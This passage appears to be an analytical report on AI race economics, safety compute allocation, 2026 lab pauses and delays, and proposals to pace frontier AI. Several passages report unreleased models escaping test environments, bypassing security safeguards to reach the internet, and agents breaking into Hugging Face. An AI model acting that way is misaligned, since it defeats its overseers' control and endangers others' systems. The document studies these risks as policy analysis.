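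Liability is missing from the 2013 model. A team that causes a disaster there is no worse off than its rivals, who suffer the same disaster. Suppose instead that the team responsible loses an extra L points through lawsuits, a ban or a ruined reputation. If no team knows any capabilities, the same reasoning as before gives

s = (L + μ(1 + L)/n) / (e + L)

again with an upper limit of 1. With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the risk of disaster from 60% to 27%, and a penalty of 1 lowers it to 10%. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan also finds a threshold in a race model with liability, beyond which waiting becomes worthwhile again.

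Penalties like these work for a break-in or a data leak, but they do little about the worst cases, since nobody would be left to sue a company after human extinction. Competition is therefore likely to distort safety spending on superintelligence more than safety spending on present dangers.

Both models also assume that each company makes a single decision. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) criticises them for this and offers a model in which companies respond to each other over time. Allowing for such responses may reverse the result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two companies that respond to each other's progress, in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a company a reason to cut corners in a single race, but over many years, watching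 rivals also lets it check that they are keeping to an agreement.

People don't necessarily behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired human players and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The experiment tested whether players respond to the size of the risk, their own attitude to risk, or their position in the race, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. The players had no regulators or customers to answer to, so the size of the effect may not carry over to companies. But if the pattern does, a company that has just lost its lead may be the most dangerous one in the race.

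### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety resources in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on aligning superintelligence. It said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

The promise did not amount to a fifth of OpenAI's compute in each of those years. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute and promises 20 of them to its safety team over four years, or 5 a year. If the company uses 100 units in the first year and triples its use each year after that, the safety team's share falls from 5% to 1.7%, then 0.6%, then 0.2%. The promise was also unclear about what counted as "secured", which could include contracts for chips that had not yet arrived.

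The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Leike as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also said that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Citing unnamed sources, Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its compute never came close to the promised 20%.

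Altman and Brockman replied with a long statement, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprinted and called a bit vague. They wrote that there was "no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI", that practical experience could help, and that OpenAI would keep doing safety research on different timescales. They gave no figure for the team's compute, so the evidence that OpenAI broke its promise comes from Leike and Fortune's unnamed sources.

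The episode fits the race models fairly well. Chips were scarce, products brought in money, and nobody outside the company could check what the team received. But competition may not explain all of it. According to Axios, OpenAI's leaders had come to believe that the best way to make AI safe was to release it to many people and find its flaws quickly. Someone who believes this may move chips from a long-term alignment team to a product to make AI safer, though the belief also strongly favors the company's commercial interests.

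The pledge doesn't seem to have set a standard for the industry either. Three years later, Anthropic used only about 6% of its research compute for safety.

By 2026, OpenAI had returned to the Superalignment team's central idea, which was to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human and have it work on alignment. The automated researcher that Pachocki describes, however, is also meant to keep OpenAI at the frontier. The work has moved from a separate team with its own promised budget to the centre of the company, where it gets far more attention.

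### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI gave up time as well as chips when it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), published in TIME on August 18, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (2026) added that OpenAI was slowing releases.

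It is hard to say how much OpenAI gave up. By September 11 it had launched GPT-6 Astra, and so many people were using the model that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company short of chips loses less from a training pause if it can use some of them to serve customers. The lasting loss is the delay to the next model. Outsiders can't measure that delay until the model comes out, and perhaps not even then.

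Altman told staff that month that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, although Siddiqui noted that agreement could be difficult. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said publicly that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he also expected the new focus on safety to have a downside, but thought it was worth accepting to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly. That argument rests on reputation, which neither race model includes.

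A second stop followed on September 26, when OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its newest models and any use of them with tools, according to 罗 (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, a commentary in the Beijing newspaper 新京报. An internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. In November, OpenAI said that this pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it at the expense of people's control over their own future.

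Both stops came after a model had escaped, so they are better evidence that a company will change its behaviour after an accident than that it will slow down before one. OpenAI announced the stops itself, and the public mostly has to take its word for what stopped and for how long. In September, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei supported slowing down, but supporting a slowdown is much easier than stopping a training run. Anthropic announced a delay two months later and did not present it as a response to OpenAI's stops.

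### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model. Anthropic had planned to start in November and will now wait at least six weeks, until January. Ortutay reports that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

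Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model to January to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", in Amodei's words, quoted by Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Customers can still use all of its current models.

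Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following. They are only about 2% of Anthropic's staff, based on LinkedIn's July figure, but they come from the teams that advance capabilities, so capability research is probably losing more than 2% of its staff. 第一财经 adds that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

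Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial. If the next American company is three months behind, the delay uses up about half of Anthropic's lead. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, so the delay uses up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that gap. The final model may be set back by less than six weeks if researchers spend the time on experiments that improve the training run, but nobody has said how the chips will be used during the delay.

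Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that would make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wants a law requiring perhaps 60 to 90 days. The company has therefore accepted about a sixth to a quarter of the delay he wants for everyone, much as the race models would predict for a company that can't be sure its rivals will wait too.

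Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, who may eventually be able to confirm the delay. For now, outsiders have only Anthropic's word for it and can't check its reasons. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Nolan mentions rumours from the weekend before the announcement that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This doesn't contradict Amodei, since a discovery isn't a safety incident. But a company may know things about its unreleased models that make caution seem more urgent to it than to outsiders.

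Anthropic was also under pressure from critics. Shortly before the share sale, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab, and on the first day of trading more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. A delay is one way to answer such criticism, so the company may also have chosen it to protect its reputation.

It is too early to know whether rivals will follow Anthropic in delaying a model. Gangwar (2026) asked this on December 1 in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* but found no answer. In an essay on the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards are good enough before crossing each new capability threshold. According to news reports, the only pause of its own that OpenAI mentioned in the essay was the one in September. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues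 predict that rivals will slow down if a commitment is credible. Anthropic alone decides when its delay ends, so the delay is a weaker commitment than one an outsider could enforce.

### What investors learn about safety

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay, and closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. In a simple race, a company that gives up part of its lead should lose value. Investors may have thought that caution would bring in more customers or spare the company trouble with regulators. They may also have concluded that its current models were good enough to sell for longer, or reacted to different news. A single day's trading can't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the idea that stock markets will always force a company to go faster.

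Customers may not want AI companies to slow down. In September, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to slow down had worried some startups that buy their models. A startup that has planned its product around next year's model has good reason to dislike a delay, even if it also wants the model to be reliable.

A company files an S-1 with the American securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Misleading investors in it can lead to lawsuits and fines, so its statements about safety deserve somewhat more trust than those in an essay or blog post. For the same reason, Dean and Larsen wanted companies to report their compute use through a similar channel.

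In its amended S-1 of November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold, set in its safety policy, for AI that speeds up AI progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. People who fear recursive self-improvement will read this as a warning, but an investor could just as well read it as a forecast that Anthropic's products are about to improve very quickly. The disclosure is useful either way, but investors can't tell from it how much the company will spend on safety.

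Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets its directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. This makes a delay easier to defend to shareholders but doesn't require the company to delay anything.

### Rules for all the rivals at once

A rule that binds every competitor avoids the main problem in the 2013 model. If such a rule raises the safety level of the five teams from 0.4 to 0.8, the risk of disaster drops from 60% to 20%, and each team still wins one time in five because all have slowed down equally.

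The rule only works if someone checks that teams follow it. A team that secretly lowers its safety level from 0.8 to 0.6 while the others comply raises its chance of winning from 20% to 30%. Its chance of building a successful AI rises from 16% to 18%, so it gains from cheating even after counting the extra danger to itself.

In September 2026, AI companies took a step in this direction by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Amodei writes that it advocates industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already promised. The first deadlines came out on December 3. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards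 for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

These six include most of the leading American developers. SpaceX is among the six, though it was absent from the employees' letter in July. Microsoft is not, and neither are the Chinese companies that Amodei estimates are 6 to 12 months behind. A company that signed can also leave a voluntary agreement when keeping to it becomes expensive, which is when competitors would gain most from its restraint.

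An agreement among rivals doesn't solve the whole problem either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which applies its model to the Accord, divides the reasons for racing into impatience, the harm that falls on other people, and the contest with rivals. Common rules mainly weaken the last of these. Six companies that no longer feared each other could still agree on a pace that suited them but was too fast for everyone else, so a government has to represent the people who have no part in the agreement.

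The deadlines require companies to have people and procedures in place, but not to reach a particular level of safety. A company could meet the December deadline by renaming an existing team. Whether the auditors can prevent this depends on what they are allowed to examine and what they can compare it with. If the companies keep to the schedule, the auditors will start a month before the minimum standards take effect.

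## Is more research enough, or must AI development slow down?

A company can hire auditors and double its safety budget without slowing its AI development. People who take the risks seriously disagree about whether that would be enough.

The best case for relying on research is that it doesn't require anyone else's agreement. A funder can pay for a new team this month, whereas a slowdown only works if rivals, and perhaps China, take part. Researchers now have capable models to study, and AI agents can already run some of the experiments for $22 an hour. Each new model also helps more with research than the last. On this view, a slowdown gives up medical and economic benefits to gain time, when more research funding could have made up for having less of it.

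Amodei rejected this view in September 2026, when he wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough.

### Amodei's reasons and his plan

Amodei gave two reasons. One was recursive self-improvement, which has sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. The other was the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same flaws could take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

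Extra money doesn't automatically help with the first problem. If safety researchers need four months to find and fix a new model's flaws, they have two months to spare when their company builds a new model every six months. But if it builds one every three months, the fixes come after the next model, even with more teams working in parallel. The fixes may still work on the newer model, but someone has to check, and by then another model is nearly ready.

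Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Without the evaluators, nobody could tell whether a company that promised to slow down had done so.

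Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. This would need government support, because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them. By November, Amodei was describing this step as cooperating with China on safety while keeping export controls in place. He expects some steps to be much harder than others and doesn't insist on the order.

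In November he also outlined a law with five principles:

| Principle | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company has to take the first step of Amodei's plan |
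| A speed limit | A company waits before using a much more capable model to improve later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Models that reach certain levels of capability need matching improvements in safety and security |

Under this law, the government could block a dangerous model's release, training or use inside the company. The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding. AI can't do this yet. He doesn't object to companies using AI to filter data or make their chips' calculations more efficient, as they have for years. A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days would give people time to examine each new model before it helps build the next, and a government agency could make the period much longer.

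The law's chances of passing depend on Congress. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Republicans have done little to regulate AI, following President Trump, who has dismissed calls for rules. Democrats take control of both the House and the Senate in January and could pass a bill, though the White House may not welcome it.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

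The main evidence for Amodei's first reason comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR relies on donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

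The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR also thinks that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

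Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, including why it gives AI most of the credit. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had made one big jump and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out.

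Faster AI progress also doesn't necessarily mean that current models are dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better methods. If the speedup comes only from better methods, those methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall speed of progress. But finding better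 methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and the compute for experiments stays the same, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast (2² to 3²).

Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that it is about twelvefold. If faster researchers build better AI and that AI makes them faster still, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive but considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

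A small experiment gives a lower number for a narrower question. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning models. METR randomly assigned them either a newer or an older Anthropic model. Those with the newer one needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. Because the experiment compares two AI models, it doesn't measure how much faster people work with either model than without AI. It also covers only one task, which a computer can score.

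### Did AI do it, or did extra chips?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but thinks METR gives AI too much credit. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them K times as much compute. Progress then goes K times as fast, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain (in logarithms) and compute for the other 45%. Applying this split to METR's estimate lowers AI's share from 80% to 0.8 × 55%, or 44%.

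METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but a company can keep its training compute growing at the same rate while giving its researchers many more chips for experiments.

The same reasoning would lower Cotra's estimate. If compute for experiments grew as fast as labour, researchers would have needed to be only two to three times as fast at first, instead of four to nine. A doubling of progress would then be weaker evidence that AI can do research without people.

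Tadepalli's argument is strongest if Anthropic could get more chips for experiments quickly and without paying much more for each. If chips were scarce, the company would have added fewer, and AI deserves more of the credit for the acceleration. It would also be fair to say that AI caused the whole acceleration, because it made the extra chips worth buying, but a lawmaker needs to know what would slow progress now. An auditor can count chips much more easily than measure how much an AI model helped with an idea, so Tadepalli's argument supports rules that limit research compute.

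### The case for a much longer slowdown

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan would gain far too little time. Its reply, Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), supports risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown. In Lifland's view, researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI helps them.

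The United States doesn't have a lead of that many years to give up, since Amodei himself estimates that Chinese models are only 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland therefore wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

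The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time each of the smaller measures would buy:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Companies wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| Companies wait 60–90 days | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |
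| Companies wait 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Companies limit capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first is a slight underestimate. The delays are short because research continues during each measure. A company that has to wait 75 days for its new model still has the old one, so it loses only the new model's advantage during those days.

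The limit on compute has a larger effect because it applies to everything researchers try. Suppose a company cuts capability research from 66% to 15% of its compute and its researchers stay as productive as before. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, progress would slow to (15/66)^0.45, or about half its former speed. Dean and Larsen, who proposed the limit, still think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put longer-lasting rules in place.

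A mistaken pause is also easier to undo than a mistaken race. If alignment turns out to be easy, people will have waited a few years unnecessarily, but companies can resume development.

But a pause has to last, and if American companies stop completely while China is nine months behind, China would catch up in about nine months. Governments would have to reach an agreement and work out how to verify it in that time, which is roughly how long it takes to train one or two models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* still suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the group's scenario *AI 2040* puts international coordination first.

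### The case against slowing down

The most common objection to slowing down is competition from China, and Amodei himself raises it against a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". A pause might delay superintelligence only a little and let authoritarian states build it first. They could then use it to dominate everyone else, and their developers might take fewer precautions than American ones.

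This is a good argument against a long American pause that China doesn't join, but a much weaker one against a short delay, because a country with a lead of several months can spend a few weeks on safety and still be ahead. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and has room to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills meant to help with this.

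Slowing down would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later, so he sees delay as harmful.

The strength of this objection depends partly on how high the risk of extinction is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year. A year's delay would then mean 20 million more deaths, or 0.25% of the world's 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, a year of extra research would have to remove a quarter of it, which is a lot to expect, but for someone who puts it at 10%, removing a fortieth would be enough.

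David Sacks and others suspect regulatory capture, in which the leading companies seek rules that protect their own position. The strongest form of this worry is that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. If testing and auditing cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would hardly notice, since it spends five times that on compute and infrastructure in a day, but a startup with a $40 million budget would lose half of it.

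The law's effect depends largely on which companies it covers and which of Amodei's principles survive in Congress. The waiting period would mostly hold back the leaders, because it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones. Compulsory audits could favor the leaders if lawmakers extended them to small developers. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for the harm they cause and states to stay free to pass stricter laws "in most areas". A company looking for protection would usually ask for less liability and a single weak national rule, although "most" leaves room for exceptions.

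Safety can be a reason not to slow down. If current models are already somewhat dangerous, staying at this level for longer creates more chances for harm. Whether a slowdown is still worthwhile depends on how much people learn in the meantime, and one recent economic model is an attempt to weigh that learning against the added risk.

### Three uses for the same chips

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* where extra compute for safety research should come from. A frontier company divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Gan's baseline, called full speed, gives 45% to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. If safety research gets more, the company must either serve customers less or slow its capability research.

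The model covers the period from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds up every month, because an AI system in use keeps having new chances to do harm. Another part comes with each step up in capability, because training a stronger system is dangerous however slowly a company does it.

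Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's models carry a risk of 2% a month and that the next step up carries a risk of 10%. If a company takes the step after five months, the risks add up to about 20%. If it waits ten months, they add up to about 30%. Waiting is safer only if researchers learn enough in the extra time to cut that 30% by more than a third.

Gan writes the danger at any moment as

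(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the risk per month, k is the risk per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising S by 0.69 halves all later risk.

Safety work therefore protects more if a company does it early. In the model, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability. A discovery that halves all later danger removes 50% of the total if researchers make it at the start, 37.5% if they make it halfway through, and nothing if they make it at the end. Customers also lose less when a company does safety research early, because it has fewer chips then and its AI models are less useful.

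To estimate how much this could achieve, Gan assumes customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months, about two months' worth. If the company uses the freed compute to keep safety research at a steady 14.8% of its total, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and gradually cuts that share to 5% by the halfway point, the probability falls to 51%. With a starting risk of 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

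Capability research doesn't slow down at all in these cases. This is the most detailed argument for the view that more research can do a great deal without a slowdown, but it leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe. To get much lower, customers have to give up more, and slowing capability research starts to matter:

| Service customers give up | Risk if capability research keeps its share | Risk if it can be cut and customers can use the freed chips afterwards | Risk if it can be cut and they can't |
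|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

At the smallest sacrifice, being able to slow down lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. At the largest sacrifice, it removes about 30% of the remaining risk if customers can use the freed chips afterwards, and about half if they can't. The resulting delay is three to five months.

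### When should capability research pay?

At the steady 14.8%, moving one more percentage point of compute to safety research reduces the danger 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. Slower capability research gives researchers more time to learn, and each point moved this way delays the end of the dangerous period by only about three days.

Customers still lose something if the compute for safety research comes from capability research instead of from them. Slower capability research makes them wait longer for better models, and for the chips it will free up once the climb in capabilities ends. The harm from the second delay depends on how many of those chips customers could use. Gan finds that the compute should come from customers alone if their share would rise above 63.5% after the climb, because a delay would then do them more harm. If their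 share would stay below that, some of the compute should come from capability research too.

The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute. Each percentage point of compute is then a smaller part of its budget, so giving one up causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers, which would put the company above 64%. But that figure includes free users and the company's own everyday use of its models. Epoch AI estimated that about half of OpenAI's compute went to research in 2025, and at that level it might be better to take compute from customers.

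All these probabilities follow from risks that Gan assumed. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treated it as the top of a range. The same example gives a 40% risk if companies take much more care. Gan interpreted this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and chose the strength of safety research to match. The model can't show that safety research works, because it starts from a guess about how well that research works.

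If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan guesses, slowing capability research would increase the danger while AI capabilities climb, because people would be exposed to it for more months and learn little in that time. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts, for example because AI that is still under control could help align its successors. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect the worst danger to begin at about that point.

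### Can money replace time?

People disagree mostly because nobody knows how long it will take to solve alignment or how much time more funding would save. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Neither estimate is based on measurement, since nobody has aligned a superintelligence before.

Gan's model includes an explicit guess about the second unknown. If safety research gets a share s of compute, people learn at

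½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

times the normal speed. Half of what they learn needs no special compute, for example because it comes from studying models already in use. The other half speeds up with extra compute, but by less and less. Learning twice as fast takes nine times as much compute, or 45% of everything the company has. Learning three times as fast would take 25 times as much, or 125%, which is impossible.

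If a company took all the compute for the doubling from capability research, capability research's share would drop from 50% of all compute to 10%. In Gan's model, it would then run at less than half its former speed if the total number of chips stayed the same. A large enough increase in safety research therefore slows AI development, unless the company takes the compute from customers instead.

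Suppose that superintelligence is two years away and that safety research does learn twice as fast from now on:

| Time alignment would take at today's effort | Time at double speed | Slowdown still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.5 years | None |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 20 years | 10 years | 8 years |

In the three-year case, more research is enough. In the five-year case, American companies could slow down for six months and probably still be ahead of China. In the other two cases, the necessary slowdown is longer than their lead, so China would have to slow down too, as the AI Futures Project argues. Money still helps in every case. Without the extra compute, even the three-year case would need a one-year slowdown, and the eight-year case would need six years instead of two.

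Since nobody knows which row is right, some people would rather tie the pace of development to what researchers have achieved than pick a number of years. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses one such proposal, from OpenAI's Pachocki. Companies would adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough, however long that took.

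Pachocki mainly measures capability by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. If a model is on average as unsure of the next word as someone choosing between eight equally likely words, its perplexity is 8 and its loss is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.1.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

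Someone would also have to judge whether a company understands its models well enough to continue. Lifland doubts that anyone can do this reliably yet, and expects any decision to block a model to be controversial. This is one reason to prefer a limit on research compute, which an auditor can check without judging whether a model is safe. But a limit on compute only slows companies down, and someone would still have to decide when lifting it would be safe.
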